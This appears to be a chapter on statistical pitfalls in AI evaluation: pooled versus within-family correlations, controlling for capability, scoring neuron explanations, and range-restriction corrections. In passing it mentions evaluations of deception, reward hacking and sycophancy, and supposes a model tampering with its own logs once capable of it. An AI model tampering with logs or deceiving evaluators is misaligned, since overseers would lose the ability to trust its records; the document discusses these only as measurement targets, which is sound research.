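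Using this score to pick a checkpoint from a single run would be no better than chance. The weight on the within-run correlation $r_w$ is so small that a score that ranked every run's checkpoints exactly backwards ($r_w = -1$) would still have a pooled correlation of 0.58.

Bliese, in *Covariance Theoreom Decomposition of Bivariate Two-Level Correlation*, documents a standard R function that computes all these parts, and cautions that decision rules based on η depend heavily on group size. If twelve unrelated models were sorted at random into three families, η² would average 0.18, so a modest η² is not evidence of real family differences.

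The formula goes back to a 1950 sociology paper in which Robinson warned that correlations between areas can differ greatly from correlations between people. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* used data from the 1930 United States census. The percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate had a correlation of 0.946 across the nine census divisions, but the correlation across individuals was 0.203. For foreign birth and illiteracy, the sign changed, from −0.619 across divisions to 0.118 across individuals. Immigrants were more often illiterate than other residents, but they tended to live in divisions where illiteracy was low.

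A reversal of this kind, called Simpson's paradox, also turned up in a machine-learning contest to predict how accurate a neural network will be on new data. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, grouped its roughly 150 image classifiers by depth, the number of layers. They studied two metrics that need only the network's weights: Alpha, which describes the shape of a distribution computed from the weights, and LogSpectralNorm, which describes their size. In the contest's second task, Alpha fell as accuracy rose within each group of equal depth, as its theory predicts, but rose with accuracy when they pooled the groups. LogSpectralNorm reversed in the other direction. Some of the trends within groups were weak. Even so, an engineer who tuned training settings at a fixed depth by following the pooled trend would have moved the wrong way. (The groups need not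 be models at all: Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, notes that differences in task difficulty can produce a high pooled correlation.)

### Shuffling families

If families differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the metric, a permutation test has to shuffle whole families. Three families allow only 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 arrangements of their average outcomes. The real arrangement is one of the six, so the one-sided p-value is at least 1/6, however strong the correlation. Treating the twelve checkpoints in the example as unrelated would give a p-value of about 0.002 from the same data.

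Four families allow only 24 arrangements, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.042, reached only if the real arrangement gives the highest correlation. Adding models to the same families doesn't lower that limit, but it does help a separate test that shuffles outcomes only within each family. Three families of four models allow 13,824 such arrangements, enough to detect a strong relation within families.

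Linguists face the same difficulty, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) tested whether the position of a language's affixes (prefixes or suffixes) correlates with whether words like "in" and "on" come before or after the noun. It estimated separate correlations between and within language families. The correlation between families was clearly positive, with a 95 percent interval of 0.49 to 0.86, but the data were inconclusive about the correlation within families. The method suits linguistics because there are many language families. With only three families of models, its results would mostly reflect the analyst's prior assumptions.

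### General capability as a common cause

Two measurements can also move together across families because both depend on how capable a model is. A stronger model tends to do better on most tests, whatever their titles. The *partial correlation* is the correlation between metric $x$ and outcome $y$ after subtracting from each what a straight-line fit on capability $c$ predicts:

$$r_{xy\cdot c} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xc}^2)(1-r_{yc}^2)}}$$

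Suppose a metric correlates with the outcome at 0.8, and capability correlates with the metric at 0.9 and with the outcome at 0.85. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 between the metric and the outcome, and their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is only about 0.15.

The partial correlation of 0.15 would roughly double, to 0.31, if capability's correlation with the outcome were 0.80 instead of 0.85. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of −0.49 to 0.69 for twelve independent models. Controlling for a noisy capability score removes only part of capability's influence. If the score in this example had a reliability of 0.8, the partial correlation would be 0.49, and most of it would still be due to capability. A high partial correlation is therefore weak evidence for a metric unless the capability score measures capability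 well.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the problem well known in AI safety with *Safetywashing*. They ran principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which models differ most, on twelve capability benchmarks and used each model's position along that direction as its capability score. This score captured 71 percent of the variance among 26 chat models. They computed Spearman's correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. For the 21 chat models with known or estimated training computation, they also correlated each safety benchmark with computation alone.

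| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Reading long texts, used in oversight research | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
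| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |

Any two benchmarks near the top of this table will correlate with each other. Capability alone would produce a correlation of about 0.67 between TruthfulQA and ETHICS, so a correlation of that size would not be evidence of a shared moral disposition. Capability alone would also produce a correlation of about −0.54 between TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test, which could hide a real positive link between truthfulness and resistance to flattery.

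The 26 models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest open models of its time. Such a wide range raises correlations with capability, which would probably be lower among leading models only. Some of the models were also closely related, such as two sizes of Llama 3, so the sample had fewer than 26 independent models.

### The June 2026 study of alignment evaluations

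Ren and colleagues studied how safety benchmarks relate to capability. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (June 2026), examines how alignment evaluations relate to one another. The researchers scored 13 models on 33 evaluations of deception, reward hacking, sycophancy, factuality and similar behaviour. Across models, the average Spearman correlation between two evaluations was 0.107. To see what chance would give, they shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models 10,000 times, and 95 percent of the shuffled averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029.

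They also averaged each model's standardised results on three tests of science, mathematics and programming into a capability score, then subtracted what that score predicted from the results of every evaluation. The average correlation fell to 0.063, still above the null interval of −0.020 to 0.029. By this measure, capability accounted for roughly two-fifths of the original correlation.

All 13 models came from OpenAI. They included successive versions of the Instant, Thinking and Codex lines, from o3 to GPT-5.5, and several small models. If models are grouped by developer, the study has only one family, so shuffling cannot test whether the pattern holds for models in general. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to this set of models.

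Even within OpenAI, the null interval is too narrow if models from the same line resemble one another. Shuffling treats the models as interchangeable, and the published interval is almost exactly what 13 independent models would give. If the 13 were similar enough to carry only as much information as four independent models, the interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.07. The average of 0.107 would still lie outside it, but the capability-adjusted value of 0.063 would fall inside.

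A wider interval also doesn't correct for a cause that moves every score in the same direction. Newer OpenAI models might do better on many evaluations because the company worked on each problem separately. The scores would then correlate across models even if no shared disposition caused it. Jagadeesh and colleagues adjusted for capability but not release date, and they report that aggregate scores on their own test of beneficial traits rose from o3 through GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Overlap between evaluations could also account for part of the average correlation. If 15 percent of the pairs measured nearly the same thing and correlated at 0.7, and the rest were uncorrelated, the average would be 0.105.

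The paper's training experiment is better evidence of a shared tendency because it doesn't depend on comparing related models. The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with equal computation, but replaced 5 percent of the training data for one of them with tasks that rewarded beneficial behaviour. That model did better than the other on 44 of 53 other evaluations.

### When differences between families belong in the claim

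Someone choosing between developers wants to know which family of models behaves better on average, so they need the between-family correlation $r_b$, whose sample size is the number of families. A laboratory choosing among checkpoints of one run needs the within-family correlation $r_w$, and the family averages are irrelevant to it. Robinson criticized sociologists for using correlations between areas when they wanted to know about individuals. A pooled correlation across developers can lead to the same mistake when the decision is about one developer's models.

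Similarly, the part of a metric that reflects capability is useful for forecasting misbehaviour across models of very different capability, but it may not be worth measuring because capability scores already exist.

### Checks for related models

Any report of a pooled correlation should include the within-family correlation and a scatter plot with a different colour for each family. Estimating the within-family correlation takes more data than people expect. With twelve models in three families, an $r_w$ of zero has a confidence interval of −0.63 to 0.63, so a useful relation is still possible. A laboratory can easily add checkpoints, but neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so they add little independent evidence. If warning scores and misbehaviour both drift during training, the step number is also a common cause, and the analyst should remove its trend before correlating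 them.

Leaving out one family at a time, such as the two Athene models in the PPE study, tests whether the metric works on a new family. With only three families, recomputing $r$ is nearly useless, because the two remaining averages always lie on a perfect line. A better test is to fit the line to two families and forecast the third. In the example of the three training runs, these forecasts miss the omitted run's average misbehaviour by 2.7, 1.1 and 0.4 percentage points. The three averages differ by at most 4 points, so the score is a poor guide to a new run.

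The easiest check is to compare a new metric with a baseline that uses only a model's size, training computation or release date. The metric should predict the outcome better than the baseline does, or improve the baseline's predictions when added to it. Training computation alone predicted TruthfulQA scores as well as the capability score that Ren and colleagues built from twelve benchmarks. In the partial-correlation example, capability explains 72.3 percent of the variance in the outcome, and adding the metric raises this to 72.9 percent. A paper could accurately report a validity coefficient of 0.8 for a metric that adds almost nothing to the prediction from capability.

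Lineage can also serve as a baseline. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a score for how differently two models generate text, and tests whether pairs with a high score fail together less often. Among 30 models, the correlation between the score and shared failure was still −0.273 after accounting for estimates from PhyloLM, a method that infers how closely models are related from their outputs. The score therefore seems to capture something besides ancestry. The 30 models form 435 pairs, but these aren't independent because each model appears in 29 of them, so a permutation test should shuffle models rather than pairs.

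## Scores for explanations of neurons and features

One of the best-known scores in interpretability research grades short descriptions of what the parts of a network respond to. The score is a pooled correlation in which the units are tokens (words or pieces of words) and the groups are the texts they come from. A *neuron* in a language model produces a number, called its *activation*, for every token the model processes. An explanation such as "words about the weather" is a claim about which tokens make the activation high.

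Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write and grade such explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. For each neuron, the metric is the activation that GPT-4 predicts from the explanation, the outcome is the real activation, and the score is the correlation between them. The texts usually used for scoring deliberately include those that activate the neuron most, so a high score may be a poor measure of how well the explanation fits ordinary text.

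### Explain, simulate, score

The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describe three steps:

1. *Explain.* The researchers run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and find the 20 that activate the neuron most. GPT-4 writes a short explanation from these texts and their activations.
2. *Simulate.* GPT-4 receives the explanation and a set of scoring texts without activations, and predicts the neuron's activation at every token.
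3. *Score.* The researchers compute Pearson's $r$ between predicted and real activations over all the tokens in the scoring texts together.

A more direct test would replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measure how much the model's output changes. Bills and colleagues considered this the better standard but thought it would take too much compute to run on every neuron. They found the correlation was a reasonable substitute.

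Most explanations scored badly. The average score was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), a later study of the same data. OpenAI highlighted just over 1,000 neurons, a third of 1 percent of the total, whose explanations scored at least 0.8. It said these explanations accounted for most of each neuron's *top-activating* behaviour, which is a narrower claim than accounting for its behaviour in general.

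### Why the scoring set includes the top texts

Bills and colleagues had two reasons for *top-and-random* scoring, which mixes the texts that activate a neuron most with texts drawn at random. First, neurons fire rarely. If a neuron fires on one text in a thousand, a sample of ten random texts has a 99 percent chance of including none that activate it, which makes the score meaningless. Second, many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so no short explanation can fit all their activity. Their strongest activations may still have a simple explanation, and a score that includes them shows how well the method might work if researchers could separate the meanings.

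Both reasons are sensible, but the resulting score is computed on a sample in which strong activations are far more common than in ordinary text. Selecting texts by activation is selecting on the outcome, which widens the outcome's spread and raises $r$, much as dropping the middle scorers does. Atkinson and Feucht call the scores on random texts generally quite low and the top-and-random scores more encouraging.

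Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, computed both kinds of score for models they had trained. Their 12-layer GPT-2 averaged 6.3 with top-and-random texts and 2.7 with random texts only, on a scale that appears to be the correlation times 100. CRATE, their own architecture, averaged 6.8 and 5.1, so its advantage was 7 percent with top-and-random texts and 92 percent with random texts only. A one-layer GPT-2 showed no inflation, scoring 8.8 with top-and-random texts and 8.9 with random texts only.

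### Explanations that are too broad

Testing an explanation on the texts that activate a neuron most strongly is a good way to find out whether it misses part of what activates the neuron, but a bad way to find out whether it covers too much. Bills and colleagues found a neuron for the phrase "don't stop" and noticed that explanations were often too broad.

Suppose such a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't", and the explanation is "the word *stop*". If "don't stop" appears in one text in 1,000 and "stop" in one text in 100, nine out of ten of the explanation's predictions of activity are wrong, and its correlation with the real activations over all texts is 0.32. But if it is scored on 25 top texts and 25 random ones, about four times in five no random text contains a misleading "stop", and the explanation scores 1. With one such text, it still scores 0.98.

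Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested for this weakness directly in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. For each neuron they studied in vision and language models, they used labels showing which inputs contain the concept that best describes it. They then corrupted the labels in two ways, each of which should lower a sound score. Deleting half of the labels at random imitates an explanation that is too narrow, and adding as many false labels as there are true ones imitates one that is too broad.

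With uniform sampling, the correlation fell for more than 99 percent of neurons in both tests. With 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent and 25 random ones, it fell for 88 percent of neurons when labels were missing but only 60 percent when there were extra labels. The researchers also used neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, and measured how consistently the correct explanation outscored incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0, ordinary correlation scored 0.88 and the top-and-random version 0.66. The small sample of 50 inputs may explain some of that gap. But a small sample alone would not explain why the correlation failed to fall so much more often for extra labels than for missing ones.

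*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether each neuron fires on all the texts that fit GPT-4's explanation of it and on no others. Even the explanations with the highest scores had high error rates.

### Scoring without the explanation

A second problem with a top-and-random set is that part of the activity is predictable without any explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) drew 400 neurons from OpenAI's release and compared GPT-4's simulations with two rules that ignore both the explanation and the words of the text.

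| Prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's simulation from the explanation | 0.160 |
| 1 for every token in the five texts listed first, 0 elsewhere | 0.227 |
| Each text's true average activation, for every token in it | 0.288 |

The rule in the second row works because OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top-activating texts first. It beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts, so it could not have used the rule. Chen thought of the rule after looking at the data. The comparison concerns the scoring set and shows how high a prediction can score on it without using the explanation.

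The split of a pooled correlation into within-group and between-group parts explains why the rules do so well. Both rules give every token in a text the same value, so their within-text part is zero. What remains is

$$r = r_b\,\eta$$

Here the groups are texts instead of model families, and η is that of the real activations, since the rule's own η is 1. If the rule uses each text's true average, $r_b$ is 1 and the score is η, which is the highest score possible for a rule that treats all the tokens in a text alike.

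An η of 0.288 means that about 8 percent of the variance lies between texts. Most of the variance comes from activations that are high on a few tokens and near zero on their neighbours. A simulator can therefore get most of the available score by putting the peaks on the right tokens. GPT-4 did this so poorly that a rule that marks whole texts as active could score higher. The texts' average activations differ because the sample includes the top texts, and the rule relies on that difference.

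Chen points out that differences between texts have some value, because an explanation deserves credit for correctly identifying the kind of text a neuron responds to. But a pooled score doesn't show how much of the credit comes from this. Chen also ran Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers, on the same 400 neurons with the same explanations. Jev averaged 0.197, 0.037 above GPT-4. Differences between texts accounted for 0.027 of that lead, so most of it is not evidence that Jev was better at locating the active tokens.

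### Fresh text, cut at random

In other scoring sets, a token's position in the text helps predict whether it is active. Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability data, stores examples for the features of *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that re-describe a model's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning, and they explain and score features in the same way as neurons. For one widely used autoencoder, Neuronpedia's examples are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation. In a sample of 500 features, 91 percent of the activating examples peaked on the ninth token. A rule that always predicts activity on the ninth token and nowhere else had an average correlation of 0.73 with the actual activity.

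Chen built a cleaner set for 49 of these features, with about ten 64-token passages of ordinary web text per feature. Half of the passages contained an activation and half were drawn at random. Activations appeared at random positions within the passages, so the rule that predicts an activation at the middle token scored 0.003.

On these passages, Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations. When Chen shuffled the explanations, so that each feature got one written for a different feature, the average fell to 0.013. The real explanation did better than the shuffled one for 46 of the 49 features. Differences within texts accounted for 0.285 of the 0.331, so most of the score came from picking out the right tokens. A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so the result probably doesn't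 depend on something peculiar to Jev.

This is good evidence that explanations can carry information about a feature. It does not show that the 0.160 for GPT-4 was too low, because the 0.331 comes from a different simulator and from features instead of neurons. Half of the fresh passages contain an activation, a much larger share than in ordinary text, so the correlation over a random sample of web text would probably be lower than 0.331.

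### Levels and rankings

Researchers often use these scores to compare autoencoders or methods of writing explanations. A shortcut that raised every score equally would not change these comparisons. Chen therefore checked whether Jev ranked the 49 features differently on Neuronpedia's centred examples and on the fresh passages. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.73. The scores on the centred examples agreed more closely with the fresh scores than with the middle-token rule's scores.

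Chen concludes that the level of a score on the affected data is weak evidence about the explanation, but that the results do not show published rankings to be wrong. The results also do not show the rankings to be right, since the test for harmful reordering missed an artificial position cue in all 200 attempts when Chen planted one for half of the features in a set of 43. Anyone who wants to rely on a published ranking would do better to rescore the features on fresh text.

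### Sampling across the range of activation

One remedy is to stop scoring only the strongest activations. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, scored more than 500 features on 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples each. They divided the activating examples into ten equal groups by strength and took ten from each. (OpenAI's data would allow something similar, because OpenAI released samples from several quantiles of activation and a completely random sample for each neuron.)

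Scoring this many examples by simulation would be expensive, so they used cheaper tests. In *detection*, a language model uses the explanation to predict whether the feature is active anywhere in a text. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the text are marked, and the model classifies them as fitting the explanation or not. With Llama 70B as the scorer, detection cost an estimated $588 per 100,000 features and fuzzing $676, against $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. The cheaper tests do not seem to be worse. Across 81 explanations, the Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

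Scoring on the wider range of examples showed that explanations written the usual way, from the top examples only, were concise and good at ruling out non-activating texts, but much less accurate for weaker activations. Explanations based on examples from the whole range were more accurate there, though some were too vague to be useful. Scoring on the top examples alone would have hidden this difference, because it tests the usual explanations only on the kind of text they were based on.

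Decile sampling corrects the range of the activating examples but not their frequency. Paulo and colleagues note that activating texts make up less than 0.01 percent of the relevant texts for a feature. Suppose a model using the explanation correctly classifies 90 percent of activating texts and 90 percent of the others. It would score 90 percent on a balanced test, but on ordinary text, where one text in 10,000 activates the feature, only about one in 1,100 of the texts it flags would actually activate it. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, also warns that randomly drawn counterexamples are a weak test of whether an explanation is too broad. For example, few random texts contain the word "stop", so they would rarely test whether an explanation of the "don't stop" neuron is too broad.

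Even when a test set covers a good range, details of its construction can reveal the answers. In Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests, the non-activating examples carried 3.6 marks on average and the activating ones 1.9. Chen tested a rule that only counts marks, given the number that non-activating examples carry. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on activating and non-activating examples, was 0.97, while language models given the explanations reached 0.84. When Chen gave both kinds of example the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the accuracy of the one language model tested again barely changed, so that model had apparently not been relying on the number of marks. This control was needed to show that the original 0.84 was less suspicious than it looked.

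### Importance sampling

Another remedy is to weight the inputs. If researchers know how much more likely they were to pick one input than another, the weights can remove the bias from oversampling while keeping its efficiency.

For the "don't stop" neuron, a sample might contain 25 texts with "don't stop", 25 with "stop" in some other phrase, and 25 without "stop". The unweighted correlation between the explanation's predictions and the real activations is about 0.71. In a collection of a million texts, however, these three groups represent 1,000, 9,000 and 990,000 texts, so each sampled text should count as 40, 360 or 39,600. The weighted correlation is 0.32, the same as in the whole collection. Weighting the usual top-and-random set would not have been enough, because four times in five that set contains no texts with "stop" in another phrase. The sample also has to include texts that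 fit the explanation but don't activate the neuron.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, applied the principle to neurons in image models, using paid human raters. The raters judge whether an image contains the concept named in the explanation, and the score is the correlation between those judgements and the neuron's activation over the whole collection of images. Having three people rate every image would cost about $600 per explanation. Rating a random sample is cheaper, but a small sample may contain no image of a rare concept.

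Their method chooses image $i$ with probability

$$q_i \propto \left|\,\bar a_i\,\bar g_i + 0.001\,\right|$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $g_i$ is a cheap guess by an existing image model at whether the concept is present, and the bars mean that both are in standard deviations from their averages. The small constant gives nearly every image some chance of selection. Images on which the activation and the guess are both unusual come up most often, because they contribute most to the correlation.

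If the collection has $N$ images, uniform sampling would pick each with probability $1/N$, so an image gets the weight $w_i = 1/(Nq_i)$. An image that was 50 times as likely to come up as under uniform sampling counts for one-fiftieth as much. With $c_i$ for the raters' verdict and $n$ for the number of images they see, the estimates are

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac1n\sum_i w_i c_i, \qquad \hat\sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i w_i (c_i-\hat\mu_c)^2$$

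$$\hat\rho = \frac1n\sum_i w_i\left(\frac{a_i-\hat\mu_a}{\hat\sigma_a}\right)\left(\frac{c_i-\hat\mu_c}{\hat\sigma_c}\right)$$

with the mean and standard deviation of the activations estimated in the same way. The last line is Pearson's correlation with each image counted according to its weight.

The researchers measured the reduction in labels using neurons in an image classifier and a labelled collection of photographs, so they could calculate the correlation over every image. Importance sampling estimated that correlation as accurately as uniform sampling did, with about one-thirtieth as many labels. The reduction was similar in a trial with real raters, although it covered only five neurons, chosen because their concepts were clear. A better way of combining the raters' answers reduced the number of ratings by a further factor of five. Together the two methods cut the estimated cost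 of a large comparison from $108,000 to $720. The work has since appeared at a computer-vision conference as *Beyond Top Activations*.

The thirtyfold reduction depends on how well the image model guesses which pictures contain the concept. If it misses some of them, those pictures will rarely be sampled, and any that are will have large weights that can greatly change the result. Sampling by activation alone also beat uniform sampling, but by less. For language models, a keyword search or a small model could supply the guess, though the reduction may not be as large.

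### Pipeline settings and untrained networks

Correct sampling does not make scores from different studies comparable. Chen cites a 2026 study by van der Ben and colleagues, who found that the settings of the scoring pipeline affected scores more than the autoencoder's architecture did. Fuzzing was the least stable score, and the settings also changed which features ranked highest. If a new autoencoder scores a few points higher than an older one did in another group's paper, the difference may therefore come from the settings. A fair comparison runs both autoencoders through the same pipeline, preferably under several settings.

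Two other 2026 studies that Chen discusses, by Heap and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues, found that autoencoders attached to transformers with random weights, or given random feature directions, scored close to properly trained ones. A random network still processes real text, so some of its units may respond consistently to particular words, and an explanation that names those words is correct. A high score therefore cannot show that a feature reflects something the model learned, which is usually what researchers care about.

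Tests that change a feature and observe the effect on the model's output may do better here. When Paulo and colleagues scored explanations by how well they described the text a model generated after such a change, trained autoencoders scored clearly differently from randomly initialized ones. Researchers who rely on correlation scores can also run their pipeline on an untrained copy of the network and report both results.

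### Two comparisons for every score

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about an explanation only if it passes two tests. The score with the real explanation must be higher than the score of every rule in a chosen set of rules that never use the explanation, and the score with a shuffled explanation must fail to beat all of those rules. Researchers should choose the rules in advance, because a long search for a clever rule would make the first test unfairly hard to pass, just as a long search for a metric produces an unfairly high correlation.

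| Scoring set | Simulator | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation | Rule without explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's texts, 400 neurons | Jev | 0.197 | 0.017 | 0.227 (first five texts) |
| Fresh passages, 49 features | Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.015 (best single position) |

The two tests detect different faults, as the first row shows. Jev's score collapses when the explanations are shuffled, so Jev was clearly using them. But a rule based on file order scores higher, so a reader could not tell from the 0.197 alone whether it reflected any understanding of the neuron. On the fresh passages Jev passes both tests, the second only narrowly. The rule in that row predicts the same position in every passage, and Chen chose the best position after seeing the data. The 0.013 for shuffled explanations would have been slightly too high if compared only with the middle-token rule, which scores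 0.003, although all three figures are close to zero.

An explanation can score higher than both a shuffled explanation and the file-order rule and still be too broad. "The word *stop*" would easily beat both when scored token by token on a top-and-random set, although it is wrong nine times out of ten on ordinary text. Only texts in which "stop" follows some other word would reveal the mistake.

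## Correcting a correlation for range and noise

Weighting can correct a designed sample only if every kind of unit had some chance of being selected. If the invented laboratory followed up only the top quarter of its checkpoints, it has no results from lower-scoring checkpoints to weight. To estimate the correlation among all checkpoints, it must either use a formula that relies on assumptions about the missing ones or collect new data.

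### Thorndike's correction for direct selection

The standard formula is the range formula solved for ρ, the correlation in the target population:

$$\rho = \frac{r}{\sqrt{u^2 + (1-u^2)\,r^2}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation in the sample and $u$ is the spread ratio of the variable on which the researchers selected. Karl Pearson derived the correction in 1903, but psychologists know it as Robert Thorndike's Case 2, which he set out in 1949. It applies to *direct selection*, in which researchers choose units by their values on the metric or the outcome itself.

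The formula corrects for both narrowed and widened spread. The top quarter of warning scores has a spread ratio of 0.49 and a correlation of 0.27, which corrects to 0.27/0.54 = 0.50. The top and bottom tenths together have a spread ratio of 1.80 and a correlation of 0.72, which corrects to 0.72/1.44 = 0.50.

*Direct Selection*, a chapter of Jané's online book, includes real data for testing the correction formula. Among 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, the correlation between the scores was 0.66. Among those with SAT scores above 1200, it was 0.43, with a spread ratio (u) of 0.51. The formula corrects 0.43 to 0.68, close to the full group's 0.66. The chapter misprints the formula, with 1/u in place of 1/u², so it is not a safe source to copy from. The *rangeCorrection* function documented on RDocumentation needs only a correlation and two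 standard deviations, so it returns a number whether or not the correction's assumptions hold.

Extreme-group studies that report Cohen's $d$ need a different conversion. If the groups' average scores on the metric are Δ population standard deviations apart, and the metric has a standard deviation of $w$ within each group on the same scale, then

$$\rho = \frac{d}{\sqrt{\Delta^2 + (1-w^2)\,d^2}}$$

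Pustejovsky (2013), *Converting from d to r to z when the Design Uses Extreme Groups*, covers how to convert a standardized mean difference ($d$) between extreme groups into a correlation, including when the groups are unequal in size. In one example, people in the top and bottom 25 percent of working memory awarded damages in invented court cases, and the two groups' awards differed by a $d$ of 1.02. If working memory is normally distributed, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38, whereas the textbook conversion would give 0.45.

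### The interval of a corrected correlation

A correction removes only systematic error. As *Effect Sizes and Artifacts* explains, dividing a correlation by a factor also divides its random error by that factor, so an upward correction makes the error larger. To see by how much, one can put both ends of Fisher's interval through the formula:

| Twelve checkpoints from | Observed r | Interval for r | Corrected r | Corrected interval |
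|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top quarter | 0.27 | −0.36 to 0.73 | 0.50 | −0.62 to 0.91 |
| The whole population, at random | 0.50 | −0.10 to 0.83 | 0.50 | −0.10 to 0.83 |
| The outer tenths | 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.78 |

(The intervals are rough, partly because the calculation treats $u$ as exactly known.)

All three samples give the same corrected correlation, but the one from the top quarter is too imprecise to be of much use. The formula leaves a correlation of zero unchanged, so it cannot make an insignificant correlation significant. The laboratory would need more than 50 checkpoints from the top quarter for the interval to exclude zero, compared with about 16 drawn at random.

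### How the assumptions fail for language models

Case 2 assumes a straight line with constant scatter over the whole target range, and a known spread in the target population.

The straight-line assumption fails when a behaviour appears only above some level of capability. For example, a model can't tamper with its own logs until it is able to find and edit them. If a laboratory studies only models below that level, its warning score will have a correlation near zero with log tampering, and the formula will return a value near zero for any target population, even though the correlation among more capable models could be strong. The formula can also give too high a value. In the English–German translation data, correcting YiSi-2's 0.92 for the extra spread from two very bad systems would give 0.59 to 0.68, although the correlation among the other 20 systems was −0.01.

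Scatter is unlikely to be constant when the outcome is a rate. With 500 tasks per checkpoint, chance shifts a misbehaviour rate of 1 percent by about 0.4 percentage points and a rate of 10 percent by about 1.3. A sample of well-behaved checkpoints therefore has less scatter than the full population, and correcting its correlation upward will tend to give too large a value. Psychological tests have the same problem near their lowest and highest scores.

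The target spread is often a guess, especially when the target population is next year's models, and the corrected correlation depends on it. An observed correlation of 0.27 becomes 0.50 after correction if $u$ is 0.49, but 0.37 if $u$ is 0.7 and 0.63 if $u$ is 0.35.

### Indirect selection

In *indirect selection*, a third variable determines which units enter the sample. Suppose a review panel rates every checkpoint, the laboratory runs its long tasks only on the better-rated half, and the panel's ratings correlate at 0.6 in magnitude with both the warning score and misbehaviour. A true correlation of 0.5 between the warning score and misbehaviour then appears as 0.35. The spread of warning scores shrinks only to 0.88 of its full value, so Case 2 raises the correlation only to 0.39.

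If the laboratory kept the panel's ratings $z$, it can use Thorndike's Case 3:

$$\rho_{xy} = \frac{r_{xy} + k\,r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1+k\,r_{xz}^2)(1+k\,r_{yz}^2)}}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{u_z^2}-1$$

Every $r$ comes from the selected sample, and $u_z$ is the spread ratio of the ratings. This correction recovers the 0.5. Le and Schmidt (2006) say that psychologists can rarely apply Case 3 because they seldom have the necessary data on the third variable. A laboratory that logs its release decisions may well have those data.

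Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, proposed a method that does without $z$. They reasoned that indirect selection narrows the spread of true scores on the metric but leaves its measurement error alone. The true scores must therefore have narrowed more than the observed ones:

$$u_T^2 = \frac{u_x^2-(1-\text{rel}_x)}{\text{rel}_x}$$

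where rel$_x$ is the metric's reliability in the target population. In one large set of job studies, a spread ratio of 0.67 for observed scores and a reliability of 0.81 gave 0.56 for true scores. The difference can be large. If a metric has a reliability of 0.8, a spread ratio of 0.7 and an observed correlation of 0.30, Case 2 gives 0.41 and this method gives 0.51. Indirect selection on a noisy metric also flattens the regression slope.

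The method assumes that selection affects the outcome only through what the metric measures. *Indirect Selection*, the next chapter of Jané's book, shows how much this assumption can change the corrected correlation. The correlation between the quantitative SAT and the ACT was 0.61 in the full data and 0.49 among people with high verbal scores. Correcting the 0.49 under this assumption gave 0.57, while letting selection affect each test separately gave 0.69.

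### The dispute in personnel psychology

Hunter and colleagues thought that psychologists had corrected too little for range restriction. They argued that selection is indirect in almost all studies of job tests, but that reviewers had used the formula for direct selection. They estimated that earlier reviews had understated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance by about 25 percent.

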